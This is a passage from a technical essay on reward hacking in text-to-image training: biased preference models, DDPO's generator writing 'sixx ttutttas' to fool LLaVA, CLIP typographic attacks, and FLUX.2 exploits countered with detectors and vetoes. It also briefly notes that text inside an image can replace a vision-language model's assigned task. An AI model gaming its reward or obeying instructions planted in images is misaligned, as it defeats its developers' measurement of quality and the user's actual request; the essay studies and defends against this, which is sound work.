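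Generators trained on such rewards show the same bias. One of them, FLUX.1-dev, was trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the unconventional prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the plain caption did. The next table gives BLIP's ratings of how well each generator rendered a requested emotion.

| Generator | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
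|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| FLUX.1-dev after DanceGRPO | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Nano Banana | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Xue and colleagues found that training on this combination of rewards slightly improved FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score. A generator can therefore get better at depicting objects, numbers and colours while getting worse at depicting sadness and anger, which GenEval does not check.

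The damage is not inevitable. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made its unconventional pictures look more conventional, but they still beat the plain ones about as often as before. FLUX.1 Krea, whose developers trained it toward their own taste instead of average taste, followed unconventional prompts better than the other FLUX models. Google's Nano Banana did well on both kinds of prompt.

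### Photographs and paintings

This comparison again uses photographs, so their realism is not in doubt. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or similar effects, which are mostly unwelcome in snapshots but common in art photography. For each one, a generator made a picture of the same content without the effect. HPSv3 scored both against a caption that asked for the effect, and on average it scored the generated picture 5.9 points higher than the photograph. The gap was 13.2 points for effects that imitate damaged or ageing film.

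A realism constraint would not help here, because the photograph that matches the request is already real. It could even do harm when a user requests heavy grain or distorted shapes, since the picture they want may look less natural than the alternative.

The scores for historical art are more striking but weaker as evidence. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, where polished AI-generated images typically score 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so the content of the paintings was recognisable.

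But scores under different captions are not strictly comparable. The photographs make a better test because both pictures in each pair share one caption.

### Average taste and one person's request

If people prefer attractive faces and polished pictures, a generator that supplies them may be well aligned. In $r = r^* + e$, the true value $r^*$ is the score that people would give, so a reward model that copies people's liking for attractive faces has no error to exploit, and optimising it is not reward hacking.

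Some developers want this result. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0 with a separate portrait reward for "facial attractiveness" and realistic skin and hair, alongside rewards for matching the prompt and for general aesthetics. Voters liked the resulting images. Even Guo and colleagues write that such behaviour is not a technical failure, because the models do what their developers trained them to do. When someone asks for "a photo of a face" without describing its looks, a pleasant face is a reasonable default.

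A user who includes the word "unattractive" in a prompt has stated what they want, and the average taste of other people is a poor reason to ignore it. The relevant value is then $r^*_u(x,c)$, the score that user $u$ would give, and the average over all raters is only an estimate of it. That average may be the best estimate available when the prompt is vague, but an explicit prompt is a better guide to what the user wants.

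A reward system can have a separate term for the prompt and still get this balance wrong. Xu and colleagues rescale each reward within a group of images for the same prompt and add them up with weights:

$$A(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_k(x)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}.$$

With equal weights, a face one standard deviation more attractive than the group's average can make up for a fit to the prompt one standard deviation below average. The portrait reward gets extra weight on portrait prompts, so a smaller gain in attractiveness can make up for the same loss of fit. The formula does not prioritize a request for an unattractive face, but this does not show how Qwen-Image-2.0 would handle one.

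The objection also assumes that the ratings express what people want. Mannering and colleagues told some participants to judge fidelity, and those participants still favoured attractive faces. Their rankings were inaccurate as judgments of fidelity, so a reward model that learned fidelity from them would be inaccurate too.

An image that satisfies the person who asked for it can also harm other people. In an experiment by Alvero and colleagues, participants rated the same real job applicants after seeing profiles with either real or AI-generated faces. Those who had seen AI-generated faces advanced 72.5% of the applicants to an interview, compared with 77.4% for those who had seen real faces. The researchers had chosen very attractive AI faces, so ordinary output may have a smaller effect.

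A pleasant default for vague prompts is therefore defensible as alignment, but overriding an explicit request is a failure. It is unclear whether this failure comes from the reward model or from its annotators' preferences. HPSv2.1 might wrongly predict which image its annotators would choose for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", which would be ordinary reward hacking. Or the annotators might choose the attractive face too, in which case HPSv2.1 has learned their preferences correctly. Showing people the prompt and asking them to choose between the images from before and after optimisation would help to settle this.

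### A perfect fit to the ratings

Even a reward model with no prediction errors would have this problem. Suppose 70% of raters prefer picture A for some prompt, 30% prefer picture B, and the model's input does not identify the user. The best Bradley–Terry fit scores A higher than B by $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points. This fit reproduces the 70/30 split exactly, but it scores A higher even for the 30% of users who prefer B.

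Optimisation then amplifies the majority preference. If the generator originally produced A and B equally often, the tilted distribution produces A 93% of the time at $\lambda = 3$ and almost 99% at $\lambda = 5$. Users who wanted B now rarely get it, even though the reward model fit the votes accurately.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the model has no data on, standard preference training combines their opinions by Borda count, which ranks each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. Under this rule, even the majority's favorite can lose when there are more than two options.

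Suppose 55% of raters rank a daring picture first, a polished one second and a dull one last, while the other 45% rank the polished picture first, the dull one second and the daring one last. The daring picture gets 55% of the votes in each of its comparisons. The polished picture gets 45% against the daring one and 100% against the dull one, an average of 72.5%. A perfectly fitted reward model therefore scores the polished picture highest, even though most raters' favourite is the daring one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this outcome "the safe average" and attributes it to the statistical form of the training loss.

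Cleaning the data can make this worse. According to Ma, Shui and colleagues, HPSv3's annotators first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and training used only the pairs where confidence in their agreement exceeded 95%. The real photographs were also limited to those that an aesthetic predictor scored in the top 10% of their category.

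These steps reduce careless votes, but they also remove honest disagreement. In the example of the three pictures, both comparisons with the daring one split 55 to 45, so the filter would discard them. Only the unanimous preference for the polished picture over the dull one would remain, and the reward model would learn nothing from these votes about the picture most people liked best.

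## Writing a number instead of drawing the animals

A reward model can also go wrong without learning anything from human ratings. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a vision-language model to describe each picture, in order to score how well it matched its prompt without paying people for labels. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like that number in the picture while drawing the wrong number of animals. Human taste doesn't explain this result, because a person who asks for six turtles would not prefer a picture of eight with a misspelled caption.

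### From picture to description to score

Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), treats every denoising step as a decision and gives a reward only for the finished image. The sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, so each step has a known probability. The training gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb E\Big[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big],$$

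where $x_0$ is the finished image and $c$ the prompt. Steps that led to a high-scoring image become more likely. Black and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and changed the weights of its denoising network.

For the match to the prompt, they computed the reward as follows:

1. The generator makes a picture from the prompt.
2. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers a question about the picture. The example in the paper is "what is happening in this image?"
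3. BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, compares the answer with the prompt.

BERTScore turns every word into a vector that depends on its context. Black and colleagues used the recall version, which in its basic form is

$$R = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i\in c}\;\max_{j\in a}\; u_i\cdot w_j ,$$

where $u_i$ are the vectors for the words of the prompt $c$, and $w_j$ those for the words of the answer $a$, all of length 1. The formula finds the closest match in the answer for each word of the prompt and averages the similarities. Extra words in the answer carry no direct penalty.

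Training then rescaled the scores separately for each prompt, subtracting a running mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This makes small differences count. Suppose the scores for "six turtles" average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An answer that contains "six" and scores 0.92 is then two standard deviations above average, which is a strong push toward whatever produced it. (These numbers are invented.)

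Black and colleagues do not state which question they used for counting. A later code file, *Pref-Restoration / DiffusionNFT / flow_grpo / prompts.py*, has several prompt functions with the same names as those in DDPO's code. Its counting function pairs a prompt such as "six turtles" with the questions "How many turtles are there in this image?" and "What animal is in this image?" This is only a hint that DDPO's counting run worked the same way.

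### Eight turtles and a field of noise

In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above a picture of eight turtles. Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, in which writing in an image misleads a model about what the image shows. They give examples but no rate, so it is unclear how often the trained generator did this.

They conclude that the writing fooled LLaVA. But the reward formula might have favored the writing even if LLaVA had read the picture perfectly. An accurate description such as "eight turtles under the words six turtles" contains a match for both words of the prompt, so it would score well too.

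The same figure shows a second failure, in which the reward was the image's JPEG file size at a fixed resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. Noise and sharp edges compress badly, so the generator added more of both until nothing recognisable remained. This reward used no learned network and measured file size correctly.

The noise is off-manifold exploitation, so a working realism constraint would have changed the outcome for file size, probably by favouring scenes with a lot of fine texture, such as gravel or foliage. The constraint would have had much less effect on the caption, which is on-manifold exploitation, because real photographs are full of shop signs, posters and labels, and a page from a children's book may well have a number and an animal's name printed above a drawing.

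DDPO changes the generator's weights, so the evidence that the captioned pictures stayed realistic comes from looking at a few samples. That evidence also depends on when training stopped. Black and colleagues report on their project page that training eventually destroyed all meaningful content under every objective. For their main results, they picked by hand the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

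A rule that keeps images close to the original model would tolerate the spelling "sixx ttutttas", even though a real sign would not read that way, because garbled letters were common in the ordinary output of generators from that period. A stricter rule that required correct spelling would push the generator toward writing a clean "six turtles", which might mislead the judge even more.

A KL penalty could still have helped if captions were rare in the original generator's output. Suppose that, for the prompt "six turtles", the original generator draws the right number in 1 picture out of 20 and adds a caption in 1 out of 1,000. In the tilted distribution, captioned pictures become more common than correct ones only if they score more than $\log(50)/\lambda$ points higher, which is about 3.9 points at $\lambda = 1$ and about 1 point at $\lambda = 4$. The penalty would help less if the original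 generator often added text.

### Why writing was easier than counting

The same kind of reward worked well on other prompts. Black and colleagues also trained on 45 animals doing one of three things: riding a bike, playing chess or washing dishes. After training, the pictures matched the prompts much better, even for some prompts that the original model had never got right, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify a style. Black and colleagues suspect that the training images showed bears washing dishes mostly in illustrations, so a cartoon was the easiest way to get the content right.

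LLaVA could evidently recognise a bear at a sink well enough to guide the training, but counting is harder for such models. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (Paiss, 2023) reports that vision-language models of the time counted reasonably well only up to two or three. Captions for more than five objects tend to use phrases like "a group of", and the numbers in captions often refer to something other than a count, such as an age or a phone model.

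If the judge outputs "six" almost as often for eight turtles as for six, drawing the right number hardly raises the score. A caption in the image that reliably makes the judge output "six" raises it more, and the same trick works for every animal. The generator also had to produce such captions by chance first, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already produces occasionally. Stable Diffusion would only have needed to make marks that the judge read as the right word, even if they were badly spelled.

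Counting prompts may also be prone to exploitation under other rewards. In a separate run, Black and colleagues trained on four prompts with ImageReward and used the LAION aesthetic predictor as an independent check. Within 25,000 scored images, the aesthetic score had fallen for one prompt, "four wolves in the park", which was the only one that tested counting. This is a single prompt, and the aesthetic predictor has its own biases.

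### Written labels that CLIP takes for objects

Two years earlier, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) had studied individual units inside CLIP's image encoder. Many responded to an idea in any form. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Multimodal neurons*, describes a unit that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs.

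If a word and an object activate the same unit, later layers may be unable to distinguish the two. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" was classified as an iPod. To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues printed a word in the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted a success when a classifier built on CLIP's units switched to the target class.

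| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Before the change, the classifier got 74.2% of the images right. The best attack succeeded 97% of the time. The researchers selected the attack words because they worked, so an arbitrary label would probably do worse. But "trash" and "meow" are not class names, which suggests that the classifier was responding to the words' meaning as well as their spelling.

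Unlike adversarial noise, this attack is visible to anyone, requires no access to the network, and works with pen and paper. Smoothing a score over tiny pixel changes, as RSA-FT does, would not stop it. Goh and colleagues compare it to the Stroop effect, in which people name the color of a word's ink more slowly and with more mistakes when the word names a different color, such as "green" in red ink. People can take longer and usually get it right, whereas CLIP had a very high error rate.

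DDPO's judge, LLaVA, is a type of model that often uses CLIP or a similar network to process images, according to *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), so it can inherit the confusion between words and things. It is less constrained than the ImageNet classifier, which had to choose a single class and had none for "an apple with a note on it". LLaVA could have described the caption as a caption, but under the recall formula this would not have affected the score.

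### Lettering in image classifiers

Classifiers can also reward lettering without reading it. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used a diffusion model to find out which features a classifier relies on. They took a photograph, added noise up to the halfway point, and removed it again while steering toward another class $y$. At each step, they shifted the image in the direction

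$$g = 0.1\,\frac{\nabla \log p(y\mid \hat x_0)}{\|\nabla \log p(y\mid \hat x_0)\|} \;-\; 0.15\,\frac{\nabla d(\hat x_0, x)}{\|\nabla d(\hat x_0, x)\|},$$

where $\hat x_0$ is the predicted clean image, $x$ the original photograph and $d$ the distance between them. The first term is reward guidance with a classifier as the reward model. The second keeps the changes small, so whatever does change should be what the classifier responds to most.

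With an ordinary classifier, this produced something close to adversarial noise. A picture of a ladybird hardly changed, yet the classifier became 99% confident that it showed a weevil. The diffusion model alone did not prevent the method from exploiting the classifier with changes not found in natural images. With a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks, the changes became visible and mostly sensible.

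Lettering was one of the exceptions. When Augustin and colleagues steered toward "granny smith", a kind of apple, the attack-resistant classifier led to text-like marks. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), which alters pixels directly instead of using a diffusion model, had found the same marks. It suggests that they appear because many training photographs of these apples carried a watermark, in particular that of the agency iStockphoto. The classifier could learn to associate lettering with the apples without understanding the letters.

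This supports the earlier point that robust training removes noise but can leave a misleading visible cue. The watermarks did not appear with two ordinary classifiers, even when the researchers corrected those classifiers' gradients using the gradients of the attack-resistant classifier. Both ordinary classifiers had first trained on a larger set of images, which may have weakened the link between watermarks and apples, but Augustin and colleagues say this needs more analysis.

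Other cues came from the training photographs in the same way. Steering toward "tench", a fish, added human hands and faces, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. Steering toward "white shark" added the bars of diving cages. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) adapted the method to insert such misleading cues into other images, which changed the predictions of an attack-resistant classifier.

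The diffusion method had a better FID than the two methods it competed with (17.6, against 25.6 and 27.9). But when 20 people looked at 44 examples from each method, they called only 34.7% of the diffusion method's images realistic.

### Written words and newer models

Vision-language models have improved a great deal since LLaVA but still treat writing in an image as evidence of what the image shows, according to *QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence. The paper describes 2022 work by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau that traces the problem to CLIP's image encoder, which mixes written and visual concepts. More recent tests find the same problem in models that answer in words, and SCAM, a 2026 benchmark by Westerhoff and colleagues, covers both digitally added text and photographs of real written labels.

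Text in an image can also act as an instruction. *QuISE* cites a 2024 experiment by Kimura and colleagues in which text inside an image replaced the model's assigned task. A reward model that follows instructions could have the same weakness, and a generator in training might then find phrases that raise its score under any prompt. These studies concern classification, answering questions and following instructions, so they do not measure how much text in a generated image would change its score. Unrequested text still appeared in images from FLUX.2 in 2026.

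Breaking the prompt into yes-or-no questions, as some newer reward systems do, would not necessarily help. A model that takes a caption as evidence could answer "yes" to "Are there six turtles?" for the same reason that LLaVA answered "six". For counting, an object detector, which GenEval uses, is safer because a written word does not add a turtle to the count. But a detector does not measure image quality, which is consistent with the drop in HPSv3 scores that He, Ye and colleagues found when they trained on GenEval without a penalty.

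## Unrequested text and photographic drift in FLUX.2

Unrequested text also appeared in images from FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator trained on a far larger set of human choices. Ban and colleagues worked with this 32-billion-parameter model, whose weights Black Forest Labs (2025) released for download. Their training made the generator more popular with human voters, but it also added stray text to some pictures and turned some requested illustrations into photographs. A realism constraint would not have caught the change to photographs, because photographs are realistic.

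### A reward model from five million votes

Ban and colleagues trained their reward model on about five million votes from Arena's leaderboard, which users cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They first removed careless voters and poor prompts. The reward model is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, with one added layer that turns its internal state into a single score. To train it on the votes, they used the Bradley–Terry formula.

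During training they randomly altered every image, shifting brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5% and adding faint noise. Its standard deviation was 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, just over one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. Each altered image kept its original vote, so the model learns to give such small changes little weight. This should help against adversarial noise and slight tints, but probably not against a change from watercolour to photograph, which is far larger.

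### Learning from its own images

The training method comes from *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). At each step, the generator makes 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The reward $R$ of an image then determines its weight $w$:

$$A = \frac{R-\mu_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}}}, \qquad w = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{A}{5},\,-1,\,1\right).$$

Here $\mu_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average reward for that prompt, and $\sigma_{\text{batch}}$ is the standard deviation of the rewards over all the images in the step. An image with an average reward has a weight of 0.5.

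The method then adds noise to the image. Let $v$ be the true direction from image to noise, $v_{\text{old}}$ the prediction of the generator that made the image, and $v_\theta$ the prediction of the generator in training. With the settings that Ban and colleagues chose, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = w\,\|v_\theta - v\|^2 + (1-w)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta) - v\|^2 .$$

The expression $2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta$ is the mirror image of the new prediction on the far side of the old one. Bringing it closer to $v$ therefore moves the new prediction away from $v$. For one image and one sample of noise, the loss is lowest at

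$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + (2w-1)\,(v - v_{\text{old}}).$$

An image one standard deviation above its prompt's average has $w = 0.6$ and pulls the prediction a fifth of the way toward itself, while an image one standard deviation below pushes the prediction away by the same amount. Training averages these effects over many images and noise levels.

The method doesn't use the reward model's gradient and learns only from images the generator has already made. This makes adversarial noise less likely, but small shifts can still accumulate over 150 training steps. The FLUX.2-dev settings also include a KL penalty, with a weight of just 0.0001.

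### Preference as the only reward

Training on preference alone kept raising the score after quality had stopped improving. To measure quality, Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the trained and untrained generators' images for 1,000 prompts from Arena users. Gemini judged each pair in both orders, and differing verdicts counted as half a win.

The best of five versions tested during training had a win rate of only 0.507 over the untrained generator under Gemini, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.533. Under GPT-5.4, the same version's win rate was 0.417. Training on PickScore alone led to win rates of 0.461 under Gemini and 0.517 under GPT-5.4. Which reward model did worse depends on the judge, but neither reward model produced a clear improvement under either judge.

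Gemini's separate judgments of looks and content help explain this. With the Arena reward model, the trained generator's images stayed at least as attractive as the original's but followed the prompt less closely, and increasingly so with more training. Since a single score covers both qualities, attractive embellishment can make up for a missing object, and the picture can still be fully realistic.

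Adding more preference models does not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on every benchmark they tried by combining PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, with extra stages for GenEval and legible text. When Ban and colleagues applied that recipe to FLUX.2-dev, the win rate was 0.290 with Gemini as the judge and 0.396 with GPT-5.4. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the sum of four general-purpose reward models gave it a win rate of only 0.382 over the untrained version. The paper attributes this to an aesthetic bias that all four reward models share and that summing them amplifies.

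### A checklist of requested content

Ban and colleagues added the checklist reward from *Arena-T2I Hard* to preserve the content of the prompt. This reward is the share of yes-or-no questions about the prompt that a vision-language model answers with "yes". A question automatically counts as "no" if it depends on another question that has failed.

For example, one user asked for a colouring-book mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. The checklist had 16 questions. Three concerned the skulls: whether there were any, whether they were tiny and whether they formed part of the mandala. A picture without skulls fails all three, so its score is at most 13/16, or about 0.81. If the questions were independent, the model might still answer "yes" to "tiny" because of another object. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, a generator trained without the dependencies between questions won 45.8% of comparisons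 with one trained with the full method.

The answers contain errors too. *Arena-T2I Hard* compared Qwen3.5-27B, a predecessor of the model Ban and colleagues used, with a human annotator on 1,810 questions about 100 images. The two agreed on 91.9% of the answers, which leaves an average of about 1.5 disagreements per image.

Training FLUX.2-dev on the checklist alone made it worse, with a win rate of about 0.37 under both judges. The pictures lost detail, and some lost the requested style or scenery. Combining the checklist with the preference reward raised the win rate to 0.589 under Gemini and 0.557 under GPT-5.4.

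The combination created its own exploit. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The trained generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues explain that extra objects can raise the checklist score by making the requested concepts easier to recognise. A wooden horse beside a teacup looks natural, so this is on-manifold exploitation of the checklist.

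### A constraint for strict prompts

A separate set of questions discourages such additions by checking for things that should be absent. One checks that the image has no prominent objects or decoration the prompt did not request. Applying this constraint to every prompt would penalise reasonable creative choices, so Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label each training prompt as strict, neutral or open. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open, since it leaves nearly everything to the generator. The constraint applies only to the strict prompts, which make up 31% of the total.

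The full reward is

$$R = \bar z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\,z_{\text{constr}}, \qquad z_k = \frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $g$ is 1 for a strict prompt and 0 otherwise. Each $z_k$ measures how far an image's raw reward $r_k$ lies above or below the average for the current step, in standard deviations. Without this rescaling, the reward with the widest range of scores would dominate. The bar over $z_{\text{pref}}$ marks a later adjustment by vetoes; without them, $\bar z_{\text{pref}}$ is simply $z_{\text{pref}}$.

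The win rate under Gemini rose to 0.642 when the constraint applied only to strict prompts, compared with 0.605 when it applied to every prompt. Applying it to every prompt also sometimes turned backgrounds plain white, even where detail would have been welcome. Gemini's labels seem accurate enough for this purpose. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with Gemini on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time.

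### Garbled napkins and photographic storybooks

Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the best version trained with all three rewards and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. It also produced cinematic photographs instead of images in the requested style. For a prompt in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the original FLUX.2-dev drew a storybook picture, while the trained version made something close to a photograph. There are no published counts for either exploit.

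Both exploits got past the checklist and the constraint. The checklist's questions cover only what the prompt mentions or implies, so none of them covers stray text. They can cover style, but failing one question out of 18 lowers the score by less than 0.06, which a higher preference score can offset. The constraint tests for photographic drift when a strict prompt names a style, but many prompts that name a style are not strict. For instance, Gemini labelled a request for Seattle in the style of the illustrator Richard Scarry as neutral.

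A constraint defined as photorealism would accept the photograph and reject the storybook picture that the user wanted. If the constraint also allowed paintings and drawings, it would accept both. The photograph is wrong only because it doesn't match the prompt, which a test of the image alone cannot detect. A strong enough KL penalty might help if the original generator seldom made photographs for such a prompt, but it would discourage them because they were improbable, not because they were unrealistic.

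Garbled text is less clearly on the manifold of real images, because real napkins rarely have nonsense words on them. A rule against misspelled words would catch it but would allow a correctly spelled slogan that nobody requested. A KL penalty might not help much, because the original generator was already prone to producing garbled text. Black Forest Labs warns in its instructions for rewriting prompts that FLUX.2 produces gibberish on signs, labels and screens unless the prompt supplies the words.

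The direction of style drift varies between reward models. The generator in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* moved toward anime, which a photorealism constraint would have opposed. Exploits also depend on the generator. Ban and colleagues gave Ideogram 4, an independently developed model, the same three rewards plus one for legible text, and saw no clear exploits. Its win rate was 0.553 under Gemini and 0.623 under GPT-5.4, compared with 0.266 and 0.285 after preference training without the checklist or constraint.

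### Vetoes that earn nothing

Ban and colleagues added a detector for each of the two exploits. The text detector checks a single image for garbled or needlessly repeated writing, whatever the prompt. The photograph detector compares the new image with one the original generator made for the same prompt and checks which looks more photographic. It applies only when the prompt asks for a style other than photography.

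If an applicable detector finds an exploit, it cancels any positive preference reward:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - V\max(z_{\text{pref}},\,0),$$

where $V$ is 1 if a detector has found something and 0 otherwise. With $V = 1$, a preference reward of 1.5 becomes 0 and a reward of −0.5 stays at −0.5. Passing the detectors adds nothing.

The alternative is to add passing the detectors to the total as a fourth reward. The generator could then earn points just by satisfying the detectors, for example by leaving out signs and labels that belong in the scene. A very attractive image could also make up for failing a detector. In the test, adding the detectors' verdicts to the reward gave a win rate of 0.526 under Gemini, compared with 0.635 for vetoes.

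The table gives the main results on FLUX.2-dev. Each row after the first lists everything that contributed to the reward, and all the numbers are win rates over the untrained generator.

| Training reward | Arena model, Gemini | Arena model, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference, checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
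| Preference, checklist, constraint on strict prompts | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| The same three with detectors as an added reward | 0.526 | 0.473 | 0.419 | 0.411 |
| The same three with vetoes | 0.635 | 0.567 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| Average of the models trained with and without vetoes | 0.660 | 0.572 | 0.626 | 0.623 |

Vetoes worked much better than an added reward, but they did not raise the overall win rate. Under Gemini, the win rate was 0.642 without vetoes and 0.635 with them, a difference well within the margin of error. Clean text accounted for 9% of the veto model's wins and 3% of the wins for the model without vetoes, which suggests that the text detector had some effect. But Ban and colleagues do not report how often either exploit occurred before and after, which would test this directly. The veto model also had more clear losses to the original generator (234) than the model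 without vetoes (204).

The effect may be weak because the formula removes positive rewards without adding a penalty. Suppose an image with garbled text has a preference reward of 1, a clean image for the same prompt has −1, and their other rewards are equal. After the veto, the preference rewards are 0 and −1, so training still favours the garbled text. The preference reward is also measured against the average over all 48 prompts in the step. If every image for a difficult prompt scores below that average, the veto has no positive reward to cancel.

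The judge's scores may also understate the benefit. Its instructions list realism among the signs of overall quality, so a photographic image could score higher on overall quality even when it scored lower on faithfulness to the prompt.

### Averaging two models

The best result came from averaging the weight changes that training had produced with and without vetoes:

$$\Delta\theta = \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_{\text{no veto}} + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta_{\text{veto}} .$$

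Averaging two models trained with different rewards raised the win rate under Gemini to 0.660. Averaging two versions from the same veto run gave only 0.644, so the benefit seems to come from combining different rewards. The models trained with different rewards also failed on mostly different prompts, with only 92 clear losses in common. Averaging may keep their shared improvements and weaken the faults particular to each, but no experiment tested this explanation. On prompts where both models had lost to the original generator, the averaged model won only 30% of the time.

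Half of the averaged model's weight changes come from training without vetoes, so the exploits may well remain in a weaker form. Its higher win rate is evidence that its pictures are better overall but does not show that the exploits are gone.

### What more votes bought

If on-manifold exploitation relies on ordinary prediction errors, more preference data should reduce it. Ban and colleagues tested the effect of more data by saving the reward model at several points during training and using each version in the same recipe, with the checklist and the strict constraint but no vetoes.

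| Preference pairs seen by the reward model | Win rate over the untrained generator |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| about 5.6 million | 0.642 |

The first 100,000 pairs brought most of the improvement, and the remaining 5.5 million added 0.035. More votes helped, but a 560-fold increase did not make up for leaving out the other rewards. The reward model trained on all the pairs had a win rate of 0.507 on its own, while the version trained on 10,000 pairs reached 0.537 with the checklist and constraint. The confidence intervals for those two results probably overlap.

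The benefit of a larger set of votes also depends on the judge. In the recipe without vetoes, the Arena reward model beat PickScore by 0.642 to 0.581 with Gemini as the judge, but PickScore won by 0.611 to 0.561 with GPT-5.4. PickScore is older and much smaller, and was trained on about a tenth as many comparisons. The experiment measures overall quality, so it does not show whether more votes made garbled text or photographic drift less common.

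Votes of the same kind may not correct a taste the voters share, just as they would not correct a preference for attractive faces. *Arena-T2I Hard* found that a generator's rank on Arena's leaderboard poorly predicted how well it followed detailed prompts. Recraft V4, for example, ranked 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of 11 leading generators on the checklist.

### A test with live voters

The strongest evidence that the training improved FLUX.2-dev comes from Arena's leaderboard, where Ban and colleagues entered their models and users voted without knowing which generator had made each image. The original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133 Elo points, the model trained without vetoes scored 1,190, and the averaged model scored 1,202. The 69-point gain corresponds to the averaged model winning about 60% of direct comparisons with the original. Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points from the recipe without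 vetoes.

The margins of error on the original and averaged scores are 14 and 13 points, so the true gain for FLUX.2-dev could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 88 points. CodeSOTA's *AI Image Generation Arena* (2025), a copy of the leaderboard, lists the public version of FLUX.2-dev at 1,150, which would make the gain 52 points. The 69-point gain is the fairer comparison because Ban and colleagues ran the original and trained models with identical settings. The trained model still scores well below the best models. By late November 2026, the eleventh-placed model had a score of 1,296, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena's rankings.

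Arena ran the leaderboard, supplied the votes that trained the reward model and employed most of the researchers, so it had a commercial interest in showing that its votes are useful for training. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Anonymous voting limits favouritism, but a generator trained to please Arena's voters should do well with those voters, and a higher rating does not show that it follows prompts better.

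The other comparisons rely on AI judges, and Gemini models also wrote the checklists, labelled the prompts and rewrote them for testing. The pattern was similar on 791 public prompts from outside Arena, where the averaged model again did best, with a win rate of 0.601, and the models with and without vetoes tied at 0.563. Human votes give some support to this kind of judging. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, people cast 1,899 votes comparing a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on PickScore and the checklist, with six alternatives. They preferred it in all six comparisons, as an earlier Gemini model had. *Arena-T2I Hard* did not test the vetoes or FLUX.2-dev.

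Ban and colleagues used a single random seed to limit computation. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, so repeating the training could reverse a difference as small as the one between 0.660 and 0.642.

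## Adding realism to the reward

KL penalties and projection constrain realism only indirectly, since neither checks whether the finished picture looks real. One could argue that the cases in the earlier sections arose because these constraints were too crude, and that a reward that scored realism directly would be enough to prevent reward hacking.

### Vivid colours, centred objects and malformed bodies

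Hong and colleagues tested a reward of this kind on Janus-Pro. They first trained the generator for about 3,000 steps on each of three existing rewards:

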